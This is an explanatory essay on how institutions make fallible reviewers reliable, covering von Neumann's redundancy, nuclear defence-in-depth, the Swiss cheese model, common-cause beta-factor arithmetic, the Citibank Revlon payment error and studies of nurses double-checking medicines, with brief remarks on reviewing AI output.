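# Second checks, layered safeguards and adverse-event review: how institutions make fallible experts reliable, and what carries over to supervising AI

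## How layered checks work and when they fail together

Hospitals, banks and insurers depend on trained people who sometimes make mistakes. Where a mistake could do serious harm, these institutions seldom let one person's decision take effect alone. For example, a pharmacist reviews a doctor's prescription, and a manager countersigns a payment. A second check is a review of one person's or system's work by another before it takes effect. Second checks are usually part of what engineers call defence-in-depth, which means several successive safeguards against the same harm, so that no single failure is enough to cause it. These safeguards also include audits and case conferences, where professionals examine a case together before a decision or after a bad outcome.

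Hospitals and insurers now also use AI to write clinical notes and assign billing codes, and they commonly ask a person to review the output. Whether the work comes from a colleague or a machine, a review is useful to the extent that it catches errors the first party missed. Two reviewers who overlook the same things catch few more errors than one would. Research in engineering, psychology and economics explains much of why some second checks succeed and others do almost nothing.

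### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Early computers ran on vacuum tubes that often failed. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could give dependable answers when every component sometimes malfunctioned. His simplest remedy was to feed the same input to three copies of the machine and accept the answer that at least two of them gave.

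Suppose each of the three copies errs with probability η, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only when two or three copies are wrong, which happens with probability 3η² − 2η³. If each copy errs 10% of the time, the majority errs 2.8% of the time. If the component that counts the votes also fails, with probability ε, the overall error rate becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³), or about 3.7% when the vote-counter fails 1% of the time.

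Von Neumann showed that repeated voting can hold errors down only if the vote-counters fail less than one-sixth of the time. Above that limit, each round of voting makes the answer worse, until it carries no information. Below it, the error rate settles slightly above the vote-counters' own failure rate. For example, vote-counters that fail 8% of the time leave a final error rate of about 10%.

All of this depends on failures being independent. Without independence, the best general guarantee von Neumann could give was an error rate no higher than ε + 3η, which is worse than the error rate of a single copy. He therefore tried to keep failures independent. In his more ambitious design, each signal travelled along a bundle of thousands of parallel lines. Lines that had split from one source would all carry the same mistake, so a device shuffled the lines between stages. He calculated that to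 run a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes for eight hours between errors, an engineer would have to replace every line with about 14,000, which he thought impractical with the technology of the time. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, makes a similar complaint about a later theorem by Edward Moore and Claude Shannon. Under the theorem, imperfect components can achieve complete reliability only if there are infinitely many of them, which to an economist means an infinite cost.

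Near the end of the lectures, von Neumann conceded that another of his assumptions was "unrealistic", namely that a component fails at a constant rate whatever its input. The assumption is even less realistic for human reviewers, since some errors are much harder to spot than others.

### Defence-in-depth in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers could not install thousands of copies of every part, so they placed different kinds of safeguard one behind another. The standard account is *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The idea began with physical barriers between radioactive material and the outside world. A water-cooled reactor typically has four: the fuel material itself, the cladding around it, the boundary of the cooling system and the containment structure. Barriers alone gave too little assurance, so engineers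 added levels of protection to keep them intact. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, they extended these levels to cover severe accidents and emergency response.

| Level | Aim | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, high quality in construction and operation |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control and protection systems, surveillance |
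| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Engineered safety features, accident procedures |
| 4 | Control severe conditions and limit their consequences | Additional measures and accident management |
| 5 | Limit the harm from a large release of radioactive material | Emergency response outside the plant |

Layered safeguards prevent errors, detect them, or help people recover from them. In a hospital, software that refuses any dose above a set maximum prevents an error. A nurse who recalculates the dose can detect one. If a patient receives the wrong dose, close monitoring and a ready antidote let staff recover from the error. A second check detects errors, and its value depends partly on the other safeguards. Good prevention leaves it fewer errors to find, and quick recovery makes the ones it misses less harmful. The IAEA's advisers put prevention first, reasoning that a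 nuclear plant behaves less predictably once it has left its normal state.

They also set two rules that apply well beyond reactors. Operators may not keep a plant running with one element of its defences missing just because the others remain, and designers may not use accident management as an excuse for weak design at earlier levels. Both rules guard against the temptation to relax one safeguard because another exists.

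The advisers call independence between levels "a key element". A fire, flood or earthquake can start an accident and also disable the equipment for dealing with it, so engineers place duplicate systems in separate rooms or behind separate walls. Identical units will all contain the same fault in design, manufacture or maintenance, and separating them does not help. Engineers protect against these faults through diversity, which means using different kinds of equipment for the same job.

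Independence also makes reliability measurable. When a plant has several independent levels, each one needs only moderate reliability and fails often enough for engineers to count the failures. With only one or two levels, each must be nearly perfect, and engineers cannot estimate a very low failure rate from a short record. Even so, the advisers accepted that probability calculations deal poorly with common causes, software and some types of human error. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still judges plants by the five levels.

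### The Swiss cheese model and its critics

Many health professionals know defence-in-depth from a drawing by the psychologist James Reason. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) compares each safeguard to a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because a hazard reaches the patient only when the holes in many slices line up for a moment.

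Reason attributed the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and rule violations of people in direct contact with the patient or the machine. Their effects are usually brief. At Chernobyl, for example, the operators broke plant procedures and switched off successive safety systems. Latent conditions, such as too few staff, untrusted alarms and unworkable instructions, come from earlier decisions by designers, managers and the writers of procedures. They may cause no harm for years. Reason thought they were the better target for safety work, because an organisation can find and repair them before anyone is hurt, whereas the exact form of the next slip is hard to foresee.

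The model comes directly from nuclear engineering. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces its first version to 1987, when Reason and the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched it on a napkin in a pub. Wreathall drew the overlapping planes and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, an Australian air-safety investigator, later compared it to cheese.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson objected that the model assumes the barriers are independent and that the holes line up partly by chance. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel faulted it for showing accidents as a straight line from cause to harm. Sidney Dekker argued that such a static picture encourages managers to perfect each component while losing sight of the whole system. Others complained that it gives practitioners no method for finding the holes in an actual workplace. The drawing can also confuse people who know it well.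 When Thomas Perneger surveyed health professionals who used the model regularly, only 30% identified an active error as one of the holes.

Larouzee and Le Coze defend the model by pointing out that Reason never offered it as a testable scientific theory, and that critics have concentrated on the simplified drawing of 2000. One of his earlier diagrams had a separate arrow running from management decisions straight to the defences, which answers part of Leveson's objection. A latent condition such as understaffing can weaken several slices at once, so his model has room for shared causes. The 2000 drawing doesn't show them, and anyone who relies on it alone will tend to conclude that another slice always helps.

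### The arithmetic of shared faults

Simple arithmetic shows how far wrong that conclusion can be. Suppose each checker has a miss rate of 30%, meaning the share of real errors they fail to catch. (Researchers have measured actual rates for nurses checking medicines; 30% is a round number for illustration.) An error gets through only if every checker misses it, so if their misses are independent, two checkers together miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, and three miss 2.7%.

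Now suppose that each checker misses 30% of errors, and that half of those misses have a common cause that makes every checker miss the same errors, such as the shared false belief behind three mistaken approvals at Citibank in 2020. The common cause alone lets through 15% of errors, however many people check. If the other misses are independent, two checkers together miss 0.15 + 0.15², or about 17%, and three miss 0.15 + 0.15³, or about 15%. The second checker catches a little over two-fifths of the errors that the first missed, but the third lowers the overall miss rate by only about two percentage points.

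Engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor, written β. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* defines it as the share of a component's failure rate that comes from common causes, and lists typical ones for machinery, among them vibration, temperature, contamination, miscalibration and poor maintenance. For n checkers with a miss rate of q, the combined miss rate is approximately

βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

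With a miss rate of 30% for each checker, the formula gives these combined rates:

| Shared fraction (β) | Two checkers | Three checkers | Four checkers | Limit, however many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 2.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 10.3% | 5.0% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 0.25 | 12.6% | 8.6% | 7.8% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 17.3% | 15.3% | 15.1% | 15.0% |
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |

Two checkers with a β of 0.25 do better than any number of checkers with a β of 0.5, so an institution that already has two checks will often gain more by making them less alike than by adding a third.

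The formula is crude because it assumes that a common cause defeats every component at the same time, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains. In practice, a misleading label might fool two reviewers out of three. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* covers several more detailed models, most of them developed in the nuclear industry, where guidance on the subject goes back to 1975. For second checks by people, though, measuring β is the larger difficulty. Someone has to give several reviewers the same errors and count how often they miss them together, because β can't be worked out from a staffing plan or from how often each reviewer errs separately.

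β depends partly on how the institution arranges the review. In an independent check, the second reviewer works from the original evidence without knowing the first answer. In a primed check, the reviewer already knows that answer and may agree with it even if it is wrong.

Keeping reviewers apart does not bring β down to zero, because some errors are harder to catch than others, a problem that von Neumann set aside. Suppose half of all errors are easy, and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard, and each reviewer misses 50%. The average miss rate is still 30%. Two reviewers who never communicate will both miss 1% of the easy errors and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% overall, compared with 9% if all errors were equally hard. Three reviewers will all miss 6.3%, compared with 2.7%. The reviewers miss the same errors because they find the same things hard, and the cure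 is the nuclear engineers' diversity, which here means using a reviewer with different training, different information or a different method.

The difficulty is acute in software because two copies of a program contain the same bugs. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) adapted the beta factor to digital control systems in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*. They look for both the shared cause and the "coupling mechanism", the feature that lets one cause affect several components at once. AI models with similar training may be coupled in this way even when different companies built them.

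### What a second approval costs

The arithmetic so far covers only the errors that get through. Checkers also raise false alarms, where they warn about or reject work that has nothing wrong with it, and every additional checker is another opportunity for one.

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz modelled this trade-off by comparing two ways of organising fallible reviewers who accept or reject projects. In what they called a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both reviewers approve it. In a polyarchy, a project that one reviewer rejects goes to the other, and either approval is enough. If a single reviewer passes a given project with probability p, the hierarchy passes it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − p)². The hierarchy therefore accepts fewer projects of every kind, good and bad.

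If two independent reviewers each pass 90% of good cases and 20% of bad ones, requiring both to approve lets through 81% of the good cases and 4% of the bad. Requiring only one approval lets through 99% of the good and 36% of the bad. Compared with using a single reviewer, requiring both approvals reduces wrong acceptances but increases wrong refusals, and accepting either approval does the reverse.

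The better arrangement depends on how common bad cases are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that 50 cases in every 1,000 are bad:

| Rule | Good cases refused (of 950) | Bad cases accepted (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 95 | 10 |
| Both must approve | about 180 | 2 |
| Either approval suffices | about 10 | 18 |

The two-approval rule stops eight more bad cases than a single reviewer does, but it also refuses about 85 more good ones. Even before counting the second reviewer's time, the rule is worthwhile only if a wrong acceptance does roughly eleven times as much damage as a wrong refusal. A tenfold overdose easily meets that condition, but a trivial invoice error probably doesn't. A refusal often does little harm because it only means that somebody looks at the case again, but a steady stream of needless queries takes attention away from serious cases.

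The table assumes that the two reviewers' errors are independent, as Sah and Stiglitz did. If half of each reviewer's wrong acceptances have a common cause, the pair accept about 11% of the bad cases instead of 4%. The second approval then stops four or five bad cases per thousand instead of eight. An institution may also want something between the two extremes. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the analysis to committees, which can set the number of votes they require and must weigh the benefit of further opinions against their cost.

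Sah and Stiglitz's 1985 paper also considers reviewers who choose their own standards, assuming each behaves sensibly. In a hierarchy, where a project needs both approvals, the lower reviewer knows that the upper one will recheck every approval, and the upper reviewer knows that the lower one has already removed the worst projects. Both do best by setting a more lenient standard than they would use if one approval were enough. This can reverse the comparison between requiring both approvals and accepting either one. When standards are fixed, a poorer pool of projects favours requiring both. In the paper's worked example with adjustable standards, accepting either approval earned more whenever good projects made up less than half of the pool.

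A reviewer's miss rate therefore depends partly on the system around the reviewer. A hospital cannot work out how often two nurses will both miss an error by measuring each nurse's miss rate alone and multiplying the two, because a nurse may perform differently when a colleague is also checking.

### When added safeguards make things worse

The reviewers in Sah and Stiglitz's model relax for good reasons. Other writers have argued that added safeguards can also do harm when people respond to them less rationally, and can even make a system more dangerous than it was without them.

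The sociologist Charles Perrow argued, with Three Mile Island as a leading example, that in some technologies the parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and trouble spreads faster than operators can understand it. He called the resulting accidents "normal", meaning that such systems will produce them sooner or later. A backup device is one more part that can interact with the rest, so adding one for safety may increase the confusion that causes accidents.

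The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the argument to people in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts had urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites, and Sagan warned that this could backfire. Each extra guard is another chance of hiring someone working with the attackers, who could cause a common-mode error, Sagan's term for a fault that disables all the components together. Guards might also shirk because others were on duty, an effect psychologists call social loafing. And an organisation that felt well protected might overcompensate by taking greater risks. Sagan observes, in a passage reprinted on the website Farnam Street, that "independence in theory (or in design) is not necessarily independence in fact".

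In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), a reply to Sagan, the nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn examined how strong these effects are, using the numbers in Sagan's illustration of shirking. In that illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards otherwise act independently, two are 84% effective together, four are 76% effective, and six are 0% effective. Bunn changed only one assumption, so that each new guard reduced the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level instead of by 15 points. The force's combined effectiveness then rose to about 92% before declining slowly as more guards were added. With a 5% reduction, it approached 100%.

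Bunn pointed out that nobody had published data showing which curve was right. He also gave reasons why larger numbers might make each guard more effective. Guards who expect to be hopelessly outgunned say they would probably run, and only a large enough force can require two people to be present for every critical task. He suggested measuring the effect in the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage, but acknowledged that guards who know they are being tested are unlikely to shirk as they might on an ordinary night. Anyone who tries to measure how well second checkers perform will face the same problem.

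Later theoretical work has mostly confirmed that the danger is possible. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a mathematical paper, derives a case in which free-riding makes a team with more backup less reliable than a smaller one. These results depend on their assumptions, and they leave Bunn's question about size unanswered.

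The main reply to Perrow and Sagan comes from research on high-reliability organisations, which do hazardous work with fewer accidents than one would expect. Social scientists based mainly at Berkeley and the University of Michigan studied nuclear aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants. They were all complex and worked under severe time pressure, the conditions that worried Perrow, yet had gone years with almost no catastrophic failures. Reason attributes their record largely to habits of mind. Their staff expect to make errors and train to recognise and correct them. They rehearse familiar failures and try to imagine new ones. In an emergency, control passes from senior managers to the experts on the spot. Staff who are always looking for the next failure are also less likely to let a backup make them complacent.

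This evidence shows that complex organisations with many safeguards can run safely for long periods, but it is weaker on why. The researchers chose their cases for their good records, so we cannot tell from them how many organisations with the same habits had accidents anyway. We also cannot separate the effect of the extra safeguards from that of unusually disciplined staff, many of whom had military backgrounds. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes Sagan's earlier book, in which he himself conceded that the organisations controlling American nuclear weapons in the Cold War had done better than anyone should reasonably have expected. He still held that the problems he found there came from limits on safety in any organisation, not from incompetence.

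## Three approvals at Citibank and an $894 million mistake

Failed second checks seldom leave a detailed public record. Citibank's payment of 11 August 2020 did, because the bank sued to recover the money and a federal judge, Jesse Furman, heard evidence about what each person involved had seen and believed. The Second Circuit's appeal ruling, *Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Management, LP* (2022), follows his findings almost word for word.

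Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million of interest to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company. It also sent them the loan's outstanding principal, about $894 million, which Revlon did not have to repay for another three years. Three people had approved the payment, and all three had understood what the bank wanted to do.

### What the bank was trying to do

In 2016 Revlon borrowed $1.8 billion from a large group of lenders. Citibank acted as the lenders' agent, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on. In August 2020 five of the lenders, all managed by one firm, were exchanging their share of the loan for a share in a newer one. Revlon owed those five their accrued interest, and for administrative convenience it decided to pay the other lenders their interest too.

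Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, had no simple way of doing this. The easiest method, and perhaps the only one, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, a total of $894 million, which triggered interest payments to every lender. To keep the principal from being paid out, staff would direct it to a "wash account", an internal account for entries in which no cash leaves the bank. They would then rebuild the loan without the five departing lenders.

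Flexcube sent every payment out by wire unless the user overrode that default. This suited the great majority of transactions, which were payments to outsiders. According to the bank's manual, a user who wanted to hold back principal had to enter the wash account in three fields, labelled FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL.

### Six eyes on one screen

Citibank required three people to review such a transaction, a rule it called "six-eye" approval. A maker enters the payment, a checker verifies it, and an approver reviews the work of both. That afternoon the maker and the checker were employees of Wipro, an Indian contractor, who worked only on Citibank business. The approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware.

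Between 5:15 and 5:45 p.m. the maker set up the payment and entered the wash account only in the PRINCIPAL field. The maker, checker and approver all believed this was enough to hold back the principal, an easy mistake given the field's label. The maker emailed the checker that the principal was going to the wash account and the interest to the lenders. The checker reviewed the entry, agreed, and passed the same description to the approver, who replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

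The emails primed both reviewers, which probably made them more likely to agree, but hiding the emails might have changed nothing. A checker who opened Flexcube without an email would still have seen the wash account in the PRINCIPAL field and drawn the same conclusion. The same mistaken belief misled all three reviewers, so they were no better than one at catching this error.

They could have caught the mistake by checking the manual, whose instruction to set the three fields had the word "ALL" in capitals. A reviewer who ticked off each field against the manual would have found two of them unset, even without understanding Flexcube any better than the maker did.

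### A warning that fitted both outcomes

When the checker took the last steps to release the payment, he saw a warning that "Funds will be sent out of the bank" and was asked whether to continue. He clicked "YES". The warning didn't show the amount or whether the money was interest, principal or both. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so he would have expected the same warning even if the maker had filled in all three fields correctly.

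Probability theory gives a simple test of whether a piece of evidence can help a checker. The evidence changes the odds that there is an error as follows:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(evidence if there is an error) ÷ P(evidence if there is none)

The warning was equally likely to appear whether or not the payment was set up correctly, so even a perfectly attentive checker would have learned nothing from it about whether there was a mistake.

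Adding the amount to the warning might not have been enough. At 6:53 p.m. the maker sent the checker supporting paperwork with screenshots that listed both $7.8 million and $894 million under the heading "Amount Paid". The maker saw nothing wrong because he assumed the larger sum had been paid into the wash account. The warning would have had to show the amount together with its destination to correct that assumption.

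People can also dismiss a clear figure. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the value into the field for the number of units, creating an order for $444 billion. The FCA, the British regulator that fined the firm, describes what followed in its *Final Notice* (2024). The software produced 711 warnings in a single window, with only the first 18 lines visible, and the trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. A final window then displayed a total of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended sale, and the trader clicked "OK".

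Limits that the trader could not override had already stopped $248 billion of the order, and later controls held back most of the remainder. The firm still sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million. During the sale, its staff checked newswires to find out why prices were moving. The *Final Notice* (2024) from a second regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, criticised two trade-monitoring teams, neither of which alerted the trader. The trader noticed the mistake about 15 minutes after placing the order.

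The trader was reviewing his or her own entry, so the incident is little evidence about second signatures. It does show the difference between a warning and a block. A warning works only if somebody reads and believes it, and people who see many warnings learn to click past them, as hospital staff do with medication alerts. The London desk had no block on the total size of an order, although its New York counterpart had had one since 2013.

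### The same checker the next morning

At about 9 a.m. on 12 August 2020, the Citibank checker began a routine task called reconciliation. He compared the payments the bank had expected to make and receive the day before with those that had actually passed through its accounts. He found surprisingly large discrepancies, and at 9:37 he emailed the approver that the money seemed to have gone out.

The day before, the same person had looked at the instructions for the payment. Now he had different evidence, because he was looking at where the money went. He may also have been fresher than he was late the previous afternoon, when the job had to be finished within a couple of hours. But he had not reconsidered how the screen worked. In the same email he still maintained that the principal "was set to wash", and he asked whether to report a technical fault.

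The approver also held on to the belief. He suspected a "tech issue", assured the technology staff that the right boxes were ticked, and sent his team an urgent message that the wash account did not work. He learned only later that day that the maker had missed two fields. At the trial he described the payment as "human error" and himself as "one of the humans responsible", according to BloombergQuint's *Citigroup Execs Tried to ‘Lessen the Pain’ of $900 Million Error*.

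Reconciliation therefore revealed the mistake to someone who still held the false belief that had caused it. The discrepancy was much stronger evidence than the warning, as an invented example shows. Suppose that one in every 1,000 such transactions sends out principal by mistake, and that a large discrepancy turns up the next day in 95% of the mistaken transactions and in one in 10,000 of the correct ones. Finding a discrepancy then raises the probability of a mistake from 0.1% to about 90%, whereas the warning would leave it at 0.1%.

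Reconciliation can also miss problems, because it works only if the two records it compares come from different sources. If a clerk types the wrong amount, and that entry produces both the payment and the bank's record of what it expected to pay, the two will match. A payment made on a forged instruction will also match the bank's record. And at Citibank, the check came about 15 hours after the money had left.

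Some people on the receiving end also noticed a mismatch. Citibank had sent each lender a statement that listed only interest. Early on 12 August, an administrator of funds managed by HPS, one of the investment firms, emailed the firm, surprised by a full repayment that was not on the statement. Yet none of the ten investment managers who later kept the money contacted Citibank or Revlon about it. People who notice an error help an institution only if they have a reason to report it, and these managers had little incentive to question a full repayment because the loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar.

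Citibank could have made a similar comparison before releasing the payment. Revlon had sent only enough for the interest, and the principal came from Citibank's own funds. The comparison would have shown $7.8 million coming in and roughly $902 million about to go out. An analysis by btw.media identifies this as the most important missing safeguard and argues that a simple size limit would have worked less well, because banks routinely make very large payments. A rule based on the borrower's funds would raise a false alarm when the bank meant to advance its own money, so it would need exceptions for those payments.

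### Getting the money back

Citibank began asking for the money back at about 2:25 p.m., nearly five hours after the checker's email. Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned roughly $385 million. Ten other managers, acting for 126 lenders, refused to return about $500 million, and Citibank sued.

In 2021 Judge Furman ruled that the lenders could keep the money, under a New York rule protecting creditors who are paid what they are owed and have no notice that the payment was a mistake. The Second Circuit vacated his judgment in September 2022, holding that the lenders had notice of the mistake and were not yet entitled to repayment. The bank recovered the money more than two years after sending it. A check that catches an error afterwards is much less valuable when recovery depends on the recipients' goodwill or on a court.

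### Eighty-one trillion dollars

In April 2024 Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The Financial Times made the error public in February 2025, in a report that The Irish Times reprinted as *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280*.

A sanctions screening system stopped four small payments to an account in Brazil. Staff soon cleared them, but they remained stuck, and the bank's technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the user had to delete. The employee did not delete them, and a second employee assigned to check the entry missed the error. Ninety minutes after the bank posted the transaction, a third employee noticed a problem with the account balances. The bank reversed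 the entry several hours later, and no money left the bank.

As with Revlon, the people who reviewed the entry missed the error, and someone looking at the accounts caught it. They probably missed it for a different reason. Revlon's reviewers had to know an obscure rule to see the mistake, but anyone who read the amount in the Brazil case should have realised it was absurd. The second employee may have looked less carefully because the correction seemed trivial.

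The accounts check also came in time, since the transfer was between two of the bank's own ledger accounts and staff could reverse it without anyone else's consent. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account*, Citi said that a payment of that size could never have gone through, and that other controls would have stopped any money leaving the bank.

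The error was unusual only in its size. In the same month, a member of Citigroup's wealth management staff pasted an account number into the dollar amount field and nearly moved about $6 billion, according to *Citi's wealth unit reports $6B near miss* (Gillespie, 2025). The bank found that mistake on the next business day. According to the internal report seen by the Financial Times, Citigroup had 10 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 in 2023. Several former regulators and risk managers called near misses of that size unusual, but banks don't have to report them, so nobody can properly compare Citigroup's record with those of its competitors. Calculating a miss rate for its reviewers would also require knowing how many errors they caught.

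Citigroup has responded mainly by removing manual steps. Gillespie reported that it has automated the process behind the $81 trillion entry and introduced a company-wide tool to vet large, anomalous payments. Boredom doesn't affect such a tool as it can a human checker, but the tool can find only the anomalies its designers thought to look for.

### What another signature can add

Second signatures are still useful despite these failures. If the maker had typed a wrong account number for one of the lenders, a checker comparing the entry with the lender's details would have had a fair chance of catching it. Requiring several signatures also makes fraud harder, because a dishonest employee has to recruit or deceive a colleague. For both purposes, having a different person look at the same entry can be enough.

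Extra approvals are unlikely to catch a misunderstanding that every signer shares. A fourth approver with the same training, reading the same screen, would almost certainly have approved the Revlon payment too.

Citibank could have made its three reviews more useful without hiring anyone. The checker could have compared each field with the manual. The approver could have worked from a separate summary showing how much Revlon had sent, how much was about to leave the bank, and who would receive it. With that summary, he could have stopped the payment even if he still believed that one field was enough.

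## Two nurses checking one dose

Citibank's reviewers seldom saw the kind of transaction they were checking, but nurses check medicines many times a shift, so researchers can count how often a second check works. In many hospitals, a second nurse must check certain medicines before a patient receives them. Both nurses compare the medicine with the doctor's order to confirm the patient, drug, dose, route and time, and both sign when they finish. For an injection, they may also check the calculation, the amount in the syringe and the pump settings.

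Early accounts of double-checking date from the 1960s, when American hospitals borrowed the idea of redundancy from engineering, as Johanna Westbrook recounts in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (2026). The practice spread around the world before anyone had tested whether it reduced errors on a ward. Westbrook, who directs a health-systems research centre at Macquarie University in Sydney, has led two of the most detailed studies of double-checking and now argues that hospitals should stop requiring it.

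### Independent checks and primed checks

Policies usually call for an independent check. After one nurse draws up a dose of insulin, the other should read the order and work out how much the syringe should hold before looking at it. *Independent Double Checks*, 2019 guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient-safety organisation, gives an example of a check that isn't independent. A nurse holds up a syringe and a vial and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" The colleague now expects to see 5 units and, because of what psychologists call confirmation bias, may see 5 even if the syringe holds 50.

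*Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the difference matters. In the experiment, 198 people worked in pairs for 32 minutes, looking for misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. People also did better when they only had to match two pieces of information than when they had to analyse and combine several.

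In a 2016 study cited by ISMP, only a quarter of practitioners thought independence was essential, and three-quarters preferred to check together. Nurses also skip the steps where independence would help most. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes observations at a British children's hospital, where nurses double-checked at least 90% of the time on 11 of 15 steps but independently recalculated the dose only about 30% of the time. Across the 14 studies in the review, nurses blamed interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free colleague. Some junior nurses were reluctant to challenge a senior one.

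### What observers saw in Sydney

In 2016, Westbrook's team studied a 340-bed children's hospital in Sydney. Hospital policy required an independent check for most medicines and did not allow nurses to share details beforehand. Trained observers shadowed 298 nurses, more than 95% of the nursing staff on nine wards, as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The observers recorded each dose without seeing the patient's chart. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked the dose then compared the record with the chart and counted the errors.

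| | Second check required | Second check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Doses with a complete second check | 3,332 | 416 |
| Doses with an independent check | 36 | 7 |
| Errors per 100 doses, with a second check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses, without one | 71 | 37 |
| Odds ratio for an error (95% confidence interval) | 0.89 (0.65–1.21) | 0.71 (0.54–0.95) |

The error rates look alarming because the researchers counted any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except mistimed doses. An odds ratio below 1 means errors were less common with a second check, after adjustment for differences between the doses. If the confidence interval includes 1, the difference could be due to chance.

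Where policy required a second check, nurses nearly always made one, but only 1% of doses received an independent check. The researchers counted a check as primed if one nurse shared details with the other at any step, so some primed checks may have been independent in most other respects. They found no significant association between required checks and either the number of errors or their potential severity.

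That result is compatible with a modest benefit. Nurses omitted or failed to complete the check on only 231 of the doses that required one, so the comparison group is small and the confidence interval is wide. Required checks probably did not halve the odds of an error, but they could have cut those odds by a fifth. Westbrook writes that the study confirmed the danger of confirmation bias. The findings are consistent with confirmation bias, but only 36 checks were independent, too few for the researchers to compare with primed ones.

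The optional checks are harder to interpret because nurses chose which doses to check. They checked more often when they were not multitasking and after 6 p.m. A nurse with time to find a colleague also has time to measure carefully, and might make fewer errors even if the colleague contributed nothing. The researchers adjusted for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances, but they could not adjust for how conscientious each nurse was or how hurried they felt.

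The way nurses chose which doses to have checked could also have hidden part of the benefit. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for an optional check, perhaps because they felt unsure. If nurses brought their colleagues the doses most likely to be wrong, the checks did more good than the odds ratio suggests. A nurse who asks for help with a particular worry may also get a more thoughtful check than one who only needs a signature. An observational study can't separate these possibilities.

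### A randomised trial with planted errors

In March 2026, Westbrook's team published a randomised trial that tested independent checks directly. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs in 41 two-hour simulations. Each pair prepared some sets of medicines under single-checking and others under independent double-checking, in random order. The researchers planted errors in the sets. The nurses gave 1,160 doses and had 640 opportunities to detect an error.

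Single-checking caught 66.3% of the errors and independent double-checking caught 77.7%. After adjustment, the researchers estimated a relative gain of 11%, with a confidence interval from 1% to 21%. Double-checking took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

If the two nurses' misses had been independent, a pair would have missed 0.337 × 0.337, or about 11% of the errors, and caught about 89%. The last column of this table applies the same calculation to the single-checking rates of nurses with different amounts of experience, so its figures are not results of the trial.

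| Nurses | Caught by single-checking | Caught by independent double-checking | Expected if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 89% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 93% |

Experienced nurses came close to the result expected if the two checks were fully independent. Among early-career nurses, a second check brought no improvement, and the small fall from 73.0% to 67.0% could easily be chance. Lack of skill doesn't explain this result, because early-career nurses did better than experienced nurses when checking alone.

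Social loafing explains part of this gap. The researchers measured loafing by comparing how many errors nurses caught alone with how many they caught as the first checker of a pair. Westbrook reports that each nurse was 10% less likely to detect a planted error when working in a pair, although the pair could still catch more between them. A 10% reduction lowers the individual detection rate from 66.3% to about 60%. Two independent nurses at that rate would catch about 84% of errors, so loafing could account for a little under half of the gap between 89% and 77.7%. This assumes that the second checker loafs as much as the first, which may not be true.

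The effect was strongest among early-career nurses, who detected 26% more errors when checking alone than as first checkers. Taken at face value, this means they found about 58% of errors as first checkers. A second nurse brought the total only to 67%, catching roughly one in five of the errors the first had missed.

Shared blind spots are the most likely explanation for the rest of the gap. A confusing label can mislead both nurses, and a wrong order can too, because both check the medicine against it.

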